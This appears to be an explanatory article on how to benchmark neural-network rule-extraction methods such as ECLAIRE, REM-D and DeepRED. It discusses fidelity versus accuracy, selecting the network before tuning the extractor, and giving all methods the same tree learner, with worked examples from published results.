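# Fair benchmarking of interpretability and rule-extraction methods: separating model selection from extraction-method tuning

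## What is compared when rule-extraction methods are benchmarked

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into a list of IF-THEN rules that a person can read. A neural network classifies an input through layers of weighted sums, and its weights give a reader almost no idea why two tumour samples were assigned to different subtypes. But a doctor can check, dispute or reject a rule over two gene measurements. Researchers have worked on rule-extraction methods since the 1990s. To benchmark them, they use several methods to extract rules from trained networks, then score how well the rules match the network and how short they are.

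Benchmark scores depend on the experimenter's decisions as well as on the methods. The experimenter trains the network, picks the rule learner that most extraction methods use as a component, and decides how many settings each method may try and which data to use for choosing the best one. When two methods score within a point or two of each other, any of these decisions can determine which ranks higher. In *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) published a benchmark together with a new method, ECLAIRE, and described their decisions in enough detail for others to examine. Newer methods exist, but few comparisons are as easy to analyze.

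### Rules, fidelity and accuracy

A rule set is a collection of statements of the form IF (x₁ > 0.5) AND (x₂ ≤ 0.5) THEN class 1, where x₁ and x₂ are input features. The part between IF and THEN is the premise, and each comparison inside it is a term. Each rule whose premise is true for an input counts as one vote for that rule's class, and the rule set predicts the class with the most votes. An input that satisfies no premise gets a default label.

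The network under explanation is the trained model whose behaviour the rules should describe. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same class, and accuracy is the share on which the rules give the true class. Write f(x) for the network's class, g(x) for the class from the rules and y for the true class. Over N inputs,

fidelity = (number of inputs with g(x) = f(x)) / N

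accuracy = (number of inputs with g(x) = y) / N

Ten invented inputs with two classes, A and B, are enough to pull the two apart.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | B | | |
| Network | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | B | A | 80% | |
| Rule set R | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | A | A | 70% | 90% |
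| Rule set S | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | B | 100% | 80% |

Rule set R describes the network better, including its mistakes. Rule set S gives the right class on inputs 5 and 10, where the network errs, so it is a better classifier but a worse description of the network. A benchmark therefore ranks R first if it uses fidelity and S first if it uses accuracy.

The two scores constrain each other. If the network has accuracy a and the rules have fidelity f, the rules' accuracy is at least a + f − 1 (when every disagreement falls on an input that the network got right) and at most 1 − |a − f|. For R, these bounds are 70% and 90%, and its accuracy is at the lower bound. High fidelity alone therefore guarantees little about accuracy. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports an example with numerical predictions, in which a linear model fitted to a network on medical insurance costs scored 0.9186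 on the paper's measure of match with the network but did worse on the true costs.

Fidelity matters if the rules are meant to explain the network, and accuracy matters if they will be used in its place. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report both for that reason. Papers also use these terms differently. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) evolve rule sets towards an "accuracy objective" that counts agreement with the network, which is fidelity in the sense above.

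A useless rule set can score highly on both measures when one class dominates. One task in the 2021 benchmark is to predict the subtype of a breast tumour, and 91.3% of the samples belong to a single subtype. A rule that always predicts this subtype would be 91.3% accurate, which is better than all five methods in the benchmark, whose accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 89.7%. For this task, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point to AUC, on which a constant prediction scores 50% whatever the class proportions. ECLAIRE reached an AUC of 77.4%, and the next best method reached 74.5%.

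Benchmarks usually use the size of a rule set as a proxy for its readability. Some papers report the number of rules and the average number of terms per rule, while others report the total number of terms, which is the product of the two. A small rule set can be useless, so size is only meaningful alongside fidelity or accuracy.

### Training, validation and test data

Researchers fit the network, and later the rules, on training data. They use validation data to choose among configurations (complete settings of a method's adjustable parameters). They should use test data only to score the chosen configuration.

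Five-fold cross-validation makes efficient use of a small dataset. The experimenter splits the data into five equal parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test part once. Papers usually report the five scores as a mean and a standard deviation. In the stratified version, each part keeps the class proportions of the whole dataset. With 1,000 samples, each round has 800 for training and 200 for testing, so each test sample accounts for half a percentage point of that round's accuracy. The scheme does not set aside validation data, so any that is needed must come from the 800 training samples.

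### Methods that look only at inputs and outputs, and methods that look inside

A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box. The simplest one replaces the true labels of the training inputs with the network's predictions, then trains an ordinary rule learner on the result. The 2021 benchmark uses C5.0 as the learner and calls this method PedC5.0. C5.0 grows a decision tree by repeatedly splitting the data at a threshold on one feature, then reads rules off the paths from root to leaf. Its parameter μ, the minimum split size, is the fewest samples a node must hold before C5.0 may split it, so a larger μ gives a smaller tree. The benchmark also runs plain C5.0 on the true labels, without the network, to check whether the network contributes anything.

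A decompositional method also uses the values inside the hidden layers. Methods that mix the two approaches are called "eclectic". Using the hidden layers can help on the XOR task, where each sample has ten random features between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 if exactly one of the first two features rounds to 1. Four rules of two terms each describe this perfectly. A tree learner can't easily find them, because a split on either feature alone leaves both halves with about as many ones as zeros, and no first split looks better than another. C5.0 and PedC5.0 both returned an empty rule set with 52.6% accuracy, the share of the larger class. A network that has learned the task has combined the two features in its hidden layers, and a tree grown on those layers can use that combination.

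In 2016, Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen showed the same effect in *DeepRED* on a harder version with eight binary inputs. Their pedagogical baseline, C4.5 (the predecessor of C5.0), never did better than guessing. DeepRED, their decompositional method, reproduced the network perfectly from 150 of the 256 possible inputs, using the 1,024 terms that this kind of rule needs for the problem. The test favoured DeepRED somewhat, because the experimenters had built that network by hand with layers that suited the task. On an artificial dataset that a decision tree can model easily, the baseline was clearly better, with fewer terms and higher fidelity. Access to the hidden layers therefore helps on some problems and hurts on others, so the choice of tasks affects which method a benchmark favours.

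### DeepRED and REM-D: replacing one term at a time

DeepRED extends an older method for networks with a single hidden layer, CRED, and the example that Zilke and colleagues take from CRED shows the principle. A tree grown on the hidden layer yields the rule

IF h₂ > 0.5 AND h₁ ≤ 0.6 THEN class 1,

where h₁ and h₂ are the values of two hidden neurons. Nobody can read that, so the method must express it through the inputs. It takes the term h₂ > 0.5, marks every training sample as true or false for this term, and grows a new tree that predicts the mark from the inputs. In the example, three rules come out: i₀ > 0.5; i₀ ≤ 0.5 AND i₁ = a; i₀ ≤ 0.5 AND i₁ = b. Then it does the same for h₁ ≤ 0.6.

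The original rule requires both terms to hold, so each replacement for one term must be combined with each replacement for the other. If h₁ ≤ 0.6 had four input rules and the other term had three, the single hidden rule would become 3 × 4 = 12 rules. In general, two terms with N₁ and N₂ replacements give N₁·N₂ rules, and a third term multiplies the total again. For a deep network, DeepRED repeats this at every layer, from the last hidden layer back to the inputs, one class at a time. It deletes contradictory rules (x < 0.1 AND x > 0.2) and redundant terms along the way, which helps, but about 46% of its runs in the 2016 experiments still ran out of memory or time.

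REM-D, which Shams, Dimanov and colleagues developed for breast cancer data in *REM*, keeps this scheme with two improvements. It uses C5.0 instead of DeepRED's C4.5. It also merges and cleans the rules after each layer, whereas DeepRED collects the rules for all layers and merges them at the end. Fewer and shorter rules therefore enter the next multiplication, but the multiplication remains, and the running time can still grow exponentially.

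### ECLAIRE: replacing the whole premise

ECLAIRE stands for Efficient CLAuse-wIse Rule Extraction. It goes through these steps:

1. Run all training inputs through the network and record the predicted class of each.
2. For one hidden layer, record the neuron values for every input and call C5.0 to learn rules from these values to the predicted class.
3. Take one of those rules and mark every training input as true or false according to whether the rule's whole premise holds.
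4. Call C5.0 again, this time to predict the mark from the original input features. Keep the rules that conclude "true" and give them the class of the hidden rule they replace.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every rule of the layer, repeat everything for every hidden layer, and pool the results.

In the CRED example, ECLAIRE would treat "h₂ > 0.5 AND h₁ ≤ 0.6" as one yes-or-no question and grow one tree for it. If one hidden rule has N₁ replacements and another has N₂, the final set holds N₁ + N₂ rules. ECLAIRE also expresses each layer's rules directly in terms of the inputs, so it can process the layers in parallel, and an error in one substitution doesn't carry over to the next.

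Counting calls to C5.0 gives a bound on the running time. A tree grown on N samples has at most N leaves, so a layer has at most N rules, and each rule triggers one more call. One call takes time of order N²m for m features, so a network with d hidden layers needs time of order dN³m. This is polynomial, but the N³ factor is still large for a dataset of 130,000 samples.

C5.0 is the intermediate extractor here, the off-the-shelf learner that each extraction method calls within its own procedure. PedC5.0 calls it once. ECLAIRE calls it once per hidden layer and once more per hidden rule, and REM-D calls it for every distinct term at every layer, for each class. The same change in μ therefore affects each method differently, because it applies once in PedC5.0 and dozens or hundreds of times in the decompositional methods, where its effects accumulate through the substitutions.

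On XOR, ECLAIRE produced 87 rules on average with a standard deviation of 16, while REM-D produced 3,337 with a standard deviation of 6,281. Shams and colleagues had seen such swings in their own work and suspected that some trained networks might be more interpretable than others and so yield fewer rules. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the swings to the method. Small changes in training data change trees a lot, and term-by-term substitution multiplies those changes. ECLAIRE's rule counts vary much less on the same tasks, which suggests that the method is at least the main cause. Differences between networks may also contribute, and a benchmark that extracts from only one network design per task has little power to separate the two causes.

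### The 2021 benchmark

The benchmark has six classification tasks. XOR is synthetic. MB-ER and MB-HIST each involve predicting a different kind of breast cancer subtype from gene activity. MAGIC and MiniBooNE come from particle physics. Letters involves identifying which of 26 capital letters a set of image statistics describes. All networks are multilayer perceptrons, in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next.

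| Task | Samples | Features | Classes | Neurons per hidden layer | Reported test accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 64, 32, 16 | 96.6% |
| MB-ER | 1,980 | 1,000 | 2 | 128, 16 | 97.9% |
| MB-HIST | 1,695 | 1,004 | 2 | 128, 16 | 91.2% |
| MAGIC | 19,020 | 10 | 2 | 64, 32, 16 | 86.3% |
| MiniBooNE | 130,065 | 50 | 2 | 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 | 97.9% |
| Letters | 20,000 | 16 | 26 | 128, 64 | 95.0% |

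Every result is a mean over five stratified folds. The experiments ran on a 2016 laptop with 16 GB of memory, ECLAIRE could use up to six threads, and any experiment that took longer than six hours ended there. The rivals are REM-D and a version of DeepRED with C5.0 in place of C4.5, which the paper marks with an asterisk, plus the two baselines C5.0 and PedC5.0. Besides fidelity, accuracy and AUC, the paper reports time, memory, number of rules and average rule length. These are the fidelities, in per cent (plain C5.0 has none, since it never sees the network):

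| Task | PedC5.0 | DeepRED* | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 91.4 |
| MB-ER | 93.0 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.7 |
| MB-HIST | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| MAGIC | 85.4 | 81.0 | 81.1 | 87.4 |
| MiniBooNE | 94.1 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 94.6 |
| Letters | 60.3 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 55.7 |

One number in the first of these tables is probably wrong. On MiniBooNE, ECLAIRE has a fidelity of 94.6% and an accuracy of 91.4%. By the bound given earlier, the network's accuracy on the same data can be at most 100 + 91.4 − 94.6 = 96.8%, but the paper reports 97.9% ± 0.3%. The paper gives the same figure for MB-ER, so the most likely explanation seems to be a copying error, which doesn't affect the ranking of the methods.

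ECLAIRE matches or beats both decompositional rivals on every task, and beats them by a wide margin on the larger datasets. Its results are closer to those of PedC5.0, a far simpler method that runs more than thirty times faster on MiniBooNE. Excluding XOR, which was chosen because trees fail on it, ECLAIRE leads PedC5.0 by 0.1 to 2.0 points on four tasks and trails it by 4.6 on Letters. Letters has 26 classes, so few samples satisfy any one hidden premise, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues think C5.0 handles such imbalanced yes-or-no questions badly. ECLAIRE's leads over PedC5.0 are small enough that the experimental set-up deserves as much attention as the algorithms.

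### Methods since 2021

The literature review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) traces a line of methods from CRED through DeepRED and REM-D to work that removes their exponential running time. *CGXplain* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) continues this line by replacing the trees in ECLAIRE with column generation, an optimisation technique that searches for a small set of rules under an explicit penalty on size. It starts from the pedagogical rule set, searches the hidden layers for rules that predict where this set errs, and adds a rule only if fidelity rises. *CORTEX* (2025) introduces a cost-sensitive method, which can weigh some errors more heavily than others, and compares six rule-based methods on networks with one and two hidden layers. NeuroRule (September 2026) returns to the pedagogical approach with an evolutionary search and can work without the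 network's original training data.

*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) builds rules from the most informative neurons of one chosen layer and also applies the method to a Transformer language model. Its comparison with ECLAIRE and CGXplain mixes two measures in a column headed "average clause length". The column gives ECLAIRE 263.0 on XOR, but the 2021 ECLAIRE paper reports 87 rules with an average of 3.03 terms, or about 264 terms in total, so the 263.0 is a total. NEUROLOGIC's entry of 6.8 must be an average, because its 10.8 clauses could not have only 6.8 terms between them. The paper highlights a result on MB-HIST, 2.7 for NEUROLOGIC against 27.8 for CGXplain, that very likely mixes the two measures as well. If so, CGXplain's average is about 5.3 terms (27.8 divided by its 5.2 clauses), and NEUROLOGIC's clauses are about half as long as CGXplain's rather than a tenth as long.

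### Four choices

Careful definitions would prevent that kind of error, but anyone who runs such a benchmark still has to make four choices that are not part of any method.

One of the things compared is the network being explained. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) compares its 94% rule accuracy on XOR with ECLAIRE's 91.8% ± 2.6%, but the 94% comes from networks with one hidden layer and the 91.8% from a network with three. The gap is smaller than the spread between folds, and even if it were larger, these two numbers would not show whether the method or the network caused it.

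The choice of intermediate extractor also affects the results. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used C5.0 in all their methods so that the comparison would concern the algorithms around it. On Letters, they also tried CART, a different tree learner, and some methods scored much higher with it.

The comparison also depends on the search budget, which is the number of configurations or the computing time each method gets for tuning. The 2021 benchmark tuned only μ, and the ranges it searched differed by task and method, partly because REM-D and DeepRED* could not finish within six hours at small values of μ.

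The last choice concerns the data that pick the winning configuration. Validation data exist for this purpose; the 2021 benchmark used the test data.

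## Choosing the network before tuning the extraction method

The choice of network comes first because the other three choices depend on it. An experimenter can vary the number of neurons, the activation function (the formula that turns a neuron's weighted sum into its output), the length of training and the random starting weights. Each combination gives a slightly different network for the same task. The experimenter has to pick one for the rules to describe, and the reason for picking it can change which extraction method performs best.

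### Two maximisations or one

Write acc(f) for the accuracy of a candidate network f, and fid(m, λ, f) for the fidelity of the rules that extraction method m produces from f with configuration λ, both on validation data. Separate selection has two steps:

1. f* = the f that maximises acc(f)
2. λ*(m) = the λ that maximises fid(m, λ, f*), for each method m

After step 1, the experimenter freezes f* and does not retrain or replace it, whatever happens in step 2. The experimenter applies every method to f* and uses the test data only at the end, to score each method with its own λ*(m).

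Joint selection has one step:

(f(m), λ(m)) = the pair (f, λ) that maximises fid(m, λ, f)

This treats the network as one more setting to tune. A less obvious version is to use one network for all methods but choose it by the score of one of them, such as the new one. The comparison looks fair because the methods share a network, but it still favours the method whose score was used to choose the network.

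A method's joint maximum is never lower than its separate maximum, because f* is among the networks that joint selection may choose. Some methods gain more than others, though. Here are invented fidelities for two networks and two methods, each with two values of μ (all in per cent):

| Network | Accuracy | X, μ = 5 | X, μ = 20 | Y, μ = 5 | Y, μ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 86 | 88 | 90 | 87 |
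| Q | 91 | 96 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

Separate selection chooses P, the more accurate network. On P, X reaches 88% and Y reaches 90%, so Y wins by two points. Joint selection chooses the network on which each method scores highest. That is Q for both methods, with 96% for X and 92% for Y, so X wins by four points. Since both methods are still compared on the same network, the ranking reverses because joint selection can choose Q, which is four points less accurate than P and which few people would deploy if they had P. X is better on Q, but a reader who has P and trusts the joint ranking will use the wrong method.

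### The argument for separate selection

The case rests on three premises:

1. People who use an extraction method already have a trained network and want rules for that one.
2. If the experimenter picks a network because one method extracts well from it, that method gets an advantage that it won't have on the user's network.
3. Fidelity scores on two networks measure agreement with two different targets.

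If all three hold, benchmark designers should choose the network as a user would, by how well it predicts, and test every method on that same network.

The premise about users fits how people have designed these methods. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues define their problem as starting from a pre-trained network. In *REMIX*, the code library they released with ECLAIRE, every extraction function for networks takes a trained network as its first argument. *Generalizability of an Automatic Explanation Method for Machine Learning Prediction Results*, a medical paper on forecasting asthma-related hospital visits, also separates the stages. It describes one model that makes the forecasts and is "typically chosen to be the most accurate one", and a set of rules that only explains the forecasts. There are exceptions, which are discussed below.

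The advantage in the second premise plausibly arises because ECLAIRE should do well on a network whose hidden neurons happen to separate the classes at clean thresholds, while PedC5.0 would gain nothing from this. A search over many networks for the highest ECLAIRE fidelity will tend to find such networks, along with some that scored well by luck.

A network that gives every input the same class is useless, but a rule set containing only a default label matches it perfectly. Choosing the network and extraction method together by fidelity would pick this network over any good one, and every method would score 100%. Smaller differences between models also affect the scores. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each input feature influenced a prediction. It measures fidelity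 differently, by how predictions change when the top-ranked features are removed. With three features removed, SHAP scored 0.858 on a random forest and 0.620 on XGBoost, another ensemble of trees. Replacing SHAP with LIME changed the score by only 0.017 on the forest and 0.002 on XGBoost. The explanation method mattered more on a neural network, where SHAP scored 0.839 and LIME scored 0.984.

*ExpProof* (2025) suggests a reason for such differences. LIME's explanations had the highest fidelity for networks trained on the German dataset, and the paper suggests that these networks may have had smoother decision boundaries. This compares networks trained on different datasets, so it is only indirect evidence about networks trained for the same task, but it makes sense that a simple explanation would fit a simple boundary better.

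### What the ECLAIRE benchmark did

In their main text, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues say they keep a "strict separation" between tuning the network and tuning the extraction method, to imitate how people would use ECLAIRE. They say they trained several networks for each task and extracted rules only from the best one. In their appendix, however, they say they selected the architecture with the "highest testing performance for rule extraction".

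This could mean that they chose the network with the highest test performance and then extracted rules from it, which would be separate selection. It could also mean that they chose the network whose extracted rules performed best in testing, which would be joint selection, presumably based on ECLAIRE's rules.

The released code suggests that the network was selected separately from tuning the extraction method. *REMIX* runs a grid search over networks, trains the chosen design and then extracts rules, and the grid search can optimise only accuracy or AUC. This evidence is not conclusive, because the code's example settings differ from the published search. They include dropout rates and a second learning rate that the appendix doesn't list, and they leave the grid search switched off. Still, the code is consistent with the main text, so the network was very likely chosen for its own performance.

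Even if it didn't, the damage would be limited to some of the tasks. The appendix allows layer widths of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 and requires each layer to be narrower than the one before, so a network with either two or three hidden layers has ten possible shapes. With three activation functions, four training lengths and two batch sizes, XOR, MAGIC and Letters had up to 240 candidates each. MiniBooNE had five hidden layers, which allow only one shape, so it had at most 18 candidates. For the two breast cancer tasks, the experimenters reused the design from the REM-D paper, so any bias there would more likely help REM-D. Joint selection would therefore matter most for results like ECLAIRE's 2.0-point lead over PedC5.0 on MAGIC, which is small enough for a favourable network to explain.

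On either reading, "testing performance" means that test data helped to determine the choice of network. Separating the stages doesn't prevent this, because it settles which score is used to choose the network but not which samples that score comes from. On the likelier reading, the same test data was used to choose the network, to choose μ for each method, and to compute the published scores. Choosing the network this way mainly inflates the network's own reported accuracy, and all methods share that network. The choice of μ is a greater concern for the ranking, because μ was tuned separately for each method and some methods could have benefited more than others.

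### The comparison in xDNN(ASP)

*xDNN(ASP)* extracts a logic program in which some rules map inputs to conditions on hidden neurons and others map those conditions to a class. The table lists its five one-hidden-layer designs for the XOR task, with accuracies in per cent. The last column gives the range in which fidelity must lie, calculated from the two accuracies using the bounds given earlier.

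| Design | Hidden neurons | Training epochs | Batch size | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 200 | 32 | 96.3 | 94.0 | 90.3–97.7 |
| 2 | 128 | 150 | 32 | 95.2 | 94.0 | 89.2–98.8 |
| 3 | 64 | 200 | 16 | 96.2 | 93.8 | 90.0–97.6 |
| 4 | 128 | 150 | 16 | 95.5 | 93.2 | 88.7–97.7 |
| 5 | 32 | 200 | 16 | 95.1 | 92.6 | 87.7–97.5 |

The paper calls these rule accuracies comparable to ECLAIRE's 91.8% ± 2.6% with three hidden layers, and the numbers don't support a stronger claim. The two set-ups must differ in more than their networks, because a plain decision tree, which uses no network, scored 84.4% in this paper and 52.6% in the ECLAIRE paper. The five designs were also selected from up to 120 combinations of settings for having "accuracy over 90%", and it is unclear whether this refers to the network or to the rules. If it refers to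 the rules, the selection favoured xDNN(ASP).

The paper also makes a better comparison, running ECLAIRE, REM-D and DeepRED on the same five network designs as xDNN(ASP). xDNN(ASP) gives more accurate rules than all three on every design. Since the methods share a network design, this is decent evidence that xDNN(ASP) does better on XOR with one hidden layer.

It is unclear whether xDNN(ASP) would also outperform ECLAIRE on deeper networks. ECLAIRE pools rules from all hidden layers, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare to the way a random forest reduces variance by combining many trees, but a network with one hidden layer gives it nothing to pool. xDNN(ASP) works backwards one layer at a time and adds an approximation at each, so having only one hidden layer keeps these to a minimum. Both facts probably help xDNN(ASP) here. On design 2, ECLAIRE's accuracy was 99.5% in one fold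 and about 65% in another, a far larger swing than on the three-layer network. The design may have caused this, but the paper doesn't report which μ it used for ECLAIRE, so poor tuning is another possible cause.

Fidelity is a further problem, because *xDNN(ASP)* defines it as the accuracy of the rules as a percentage of the accuracy of the network. That ratio doesn't measure whether the two agree on individual inputs. In one fold of ECLAIRE's XOR results, which *REMIX* prints in full, the network was right on 187 of 200 test samples and the rules were right on 186, so the ratio is 99.5%. But the two gave different answers on 15 samples (the network was right on eight of these and the rules on seven), so fidelity measured as agreement was 92.5%. The ratio can also exceed 100%, and would be 125% for rule set S in the ten-input example.

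ECLAIRE's published fidelity on XOR, 91.4%, is within the possible range for all five designs, so the published accuracies can't show whether xDNN(ASP) matches its networks more closely than ECLAIRE matches its own.

### When joint tuning is the right choice

Some people train a network only as a step towards a readable classifier. *From MLPs to Logic* (Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, 2026) describes such a pipeline for clinical classification. It extracts rules from a trained network and rebuilds them into a new network with fixed rules, which makes the predictions. A less accurate starting network is acceptable here if it leads to better final rules.

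Extraction can also guide the design of a network still under development. On a harder version of XOR with three relevant features, *xDNN(ASP)* scored the hidden neurons by how often they appeared in the extracted program. Only a few mattered much, so it cut the hidden layer from 128 neurons to 10. The network's accuracy rose from 91.9% to 92.1%, while the rules' accuracy fell from 83.4% to 82.8%.

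Joint tuning is right in such cases, but it changes what the benchmark should measure. The score should be the accuracy of the final rules on the true labels, together with their size, since fidelity to a network doesn't matter if the network will be thrown away. Every method should be free to search the same set of networks. Plain C5.0 also becomes a serious competitor. In the ECLAIRE paper, ECLAIRE is more accurate than C5.0 on three datasets (XOR, MB-ER and MAGIC) and less accurate on three others (MB-HIST, MiniBooNE and Letters).

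A benchmark like this ranks whole pipelines. If "network search plus ECLAIRE" beats "network search plus REM-D", the difference may come partly from the search, so someone with a finished network can't assume the same ranking will hold for that network.

### A single network is a sample of one

Freezing one network leaves the result partly to luck. In the invented table, Y won because P happened to be the most accurate network, and X might have won on another network with 95% accuracy. Selecting the network separately removes the bias towards one method, but the result still depends on which network was chosen.

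Work on language models shows most clearly how much networks of equal accuracy can differ. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained 200 copies of the same model on each dataset, changing only the random seed. The seed controlled the order of the training data, which neurons were randomly switched off during training, and the starting weights of the final layer. They kept copies whose accuracies did not differ significantly and scored each word's relevance to a prediction with a deterministic method, so any variation in the explanations came from the copies themselves. Then they measured how closely each copy's explanation correlated with the average of the others.

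When one class of sentences contained the name "John" and the other contained "James", the explanations agreed almost perfectly. When a random word replaced "James", the correlation for that class dropped to about 0.7, although a model can still learn this task perfectly. Differences between tasks had an even larger effect. The number of networks a benchmark needs therefore depends on the task, and an experimenter can't know it in advance.

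For rule extraction, the best available data are the five XOR networks in *REMIX*, which share one design and one set of training settings:

| Fold | Network accuracy (%) | ECLAIRE fidelity (%) | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0 | 87.5 | 79 |
| 2 | 93.5 | 92.5 | 76 |
| 3 | 98.5 | 94.0 | 77 |
| 4 | 95.5 | 90.0 | 119 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 93.0 | 84 |

The second most accurate network has the lowest fidelity, and accuracy and fidelity are practically uncorrelated across the five networks. However, each fold has its own training and test samples. With 200 test samples, chance alone would make fidelities near 91% vary with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, and the observed standard deviation is 2.4. The networks may well differ in how easily ECLAIRE can describe them, but five folds are too few to show it.

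A small number of runs can also mislead when a method sometimes fails completely. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) tests attacks that copy a network by querying it, and also measures fidelity, or how often the copy agrees with the original. With the same number of queries, one attack had a mean fidelity of 28.4% over three seeds and 50.7% over ten. The copy predicted a single class for every input in all three original runs, but in only three of the ten later runs.

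The remedy is to keep the two stages and repeat them on several networks. In place of a single f*, the experimenter takes every network whose validation accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the best, or a random sample of these, much as Loncour and colleagues did. The single best network is often an arbitrary choice anyway. Designs 1 and 3 in the xDNN(ASP) table differ by 0.1 points, or one sample in 1,000. The experimenter should fix the list before running any extraction method, then tune each method on each network. For methods A and B on network k, the quantity to report is

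D(k) = fidelity of A on network k − fidelity of B on network k,

with its mean and its spread over all networks. If a network is equally hard for both methods, the difficulty cancels out in the subtraction.

Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, made this kind of within-network comparison on 15 datasets. They trained one network per dataset, applied five pedagogical methods to it, and scored the extracted rules on eight measures. They used the Friedman test, which ranks the methods within each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. They did not find enough evidence on these measures to call any method superior. The experiment covers a good range of tasks, but with only one network per dataset, it doesn't measure how much retraining would change the ranking.

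Retraining the same network design with a new seed shows whether a result depends on luck in training. Changing the depth or width shows whether the result carries over to other designs, a test missing from the comparison between xDNN(ASP) and ECLAIRE. Tests on larger networks can't replace tests on smaller ones, or the reverse. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that explanations of image classifiers did not reliably get better at pointing to the right part of the image as the models grew.

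The ECLAIRE benchmark trained a new network for each of five folds, so the network and the data changed together. Training five seeds within each fold would separate the two effects but require 25 networks per task. At the published speeds and for a single value of μ, ECLAIRE would take less than two minutes to extract rules from 25 XOR networks and about 20 hours for 25 MiniBooNE networks. An experimenter with little computing time could use all 25 networks on the small tasks and fewer on MiniBooNE.

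## Giving every method the same intermediate extractor

Even when applied to the same network, extraction methods can differ in the off-the-shelf learner they use to grow trees. ECLAIRE, REM-D, DeepRED and the pedagogical baseline all rely on such a learner, and each could use a different one. If method A uses a better learner than method B, the gap between their scores confounds the effect of the design with the effect of the learner.

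Write F(A, a) for the fidelity of method A with learner a, and F(B, b) for the fidelity of method B with learner b. The gap between them splits into two parts:

F(A, a) − F(B, b) = [F(A, b) − F(B, b)] + [F(A, a) − F(A, b)]

The left bracket is the difference between the two designs when both use learner b, and the right bracket is what A gains by switching from b to a. Both brackets contain F(A, b), the score of method A with B's learner, so a benchmark that never runs this combination can't separate the two parts.

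### Why the ECLAIRE benchmark used C5.0 throughout

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used C5.0 as the rule learner in every method to compare only the algorithms, although ECLAIRE accepts any rule learner and could have used a newer one than the other methods. They acknowledge that this limits the evaluation to a single learner when newer ones exist, such as column generation.

The benchmark replaced DeepRED's learner, C4.5, with C5.0, partly because nobody maintained an up-to-date implementation of DeepRED. The paper states that the upgraded version performs better than the original. This made it harder for ECLAIRE to outperform DeepRED, which is a good sign in a paper that introduces ECLAIRE.

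Using C5.0 in both DeepRED* and REM-D also makes their comparison easier to interpret, because the main remaining difference is when they merge their rules. Their fidelities are within 0.1 points of each other on five of the six tasks and 0.9 points apart on MiniBooNE, where they also ended up with different values of μ. REM-D is 1.3 to 4 times as fast. Merging early therefore seems to save time without making the rules more faithful. Any clear lead in fidelity that REM-D had over the original DeepRED would probably come mostly from C5.0.

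### Replacing C5.0 with CART on Letters

Letters is the only task on which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues changed the learner. C5.0 trained directly on the true labels reached only 63.1% accuracy there, well below what other rule learners had achieved in earlier work. CART reached 86.0%. They then put CART inside every extraction method and ran the comparison again on the same network design. These are the fidelities in per cent, with standard deviations over five folds:

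| Method | With C5.0 | With CART | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical baseline | 60.3 ± 3.4 | 85.2 ± 0.5 | 24.9 |
| DeepRED | 4.1 ± 0.3 | 9.0 ± 1.0 | 4.9 |
| REM-D | 4.0 ± 0.4 | 11.1 ± 2.3 | 7.1 |
| ECLAIRE | 55.7 ± 4.3 | 85.3 ± 0.7 | 29.6 |
| ECLAIRE with inputs | 64.7 ± 2.7 | 88.8 ± 0.4 | 24.1 |

The variant "ECLAIRE with inputs" treats the input features as one more layer to learn rules from. In effect, it pools ECLAIRE's rules with something close to the pedagogical rule set.

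The paper concludes that the "same relative ranking" holds with CART, but this isn't true of ECLAIRE itself, which trails the pedagogical baseline by 4.6 points with C5.0 and leads it by 0.1 with CART. The variant does come first with both learners, and DeepRED and REM-D stay far behind.

If the five folds are treated as independent, the 4.6-point gap with C5.0 has a standard error of √((3.4² + 4.3²) / 5), or about 2.5 points. The gap is then 1.9 standard errors, a little short of the 2.3 that a conventional test would require with so few folds. With CART, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so the 0.1-point lead is effectively a tie. ECLAIRE is probably worse than the baseline with C5.0 and about equal to it with CART. Both methods explained the same networks on the same folds, so comparing them fold by fold would give a more sensitive test, but the paper reports only means and standard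 deviations.

Although ECLAIRE with CART tied with the baseline, it produced 3,706 rules in 100 seconds, compared with the baseline's 1,094 rules in 1.7 seconds. Someone who has CART and a network trained on Letters has little reason to prefer ECLAIRE to the baseline, although the variant's extra 3.6 points may make it worth using.

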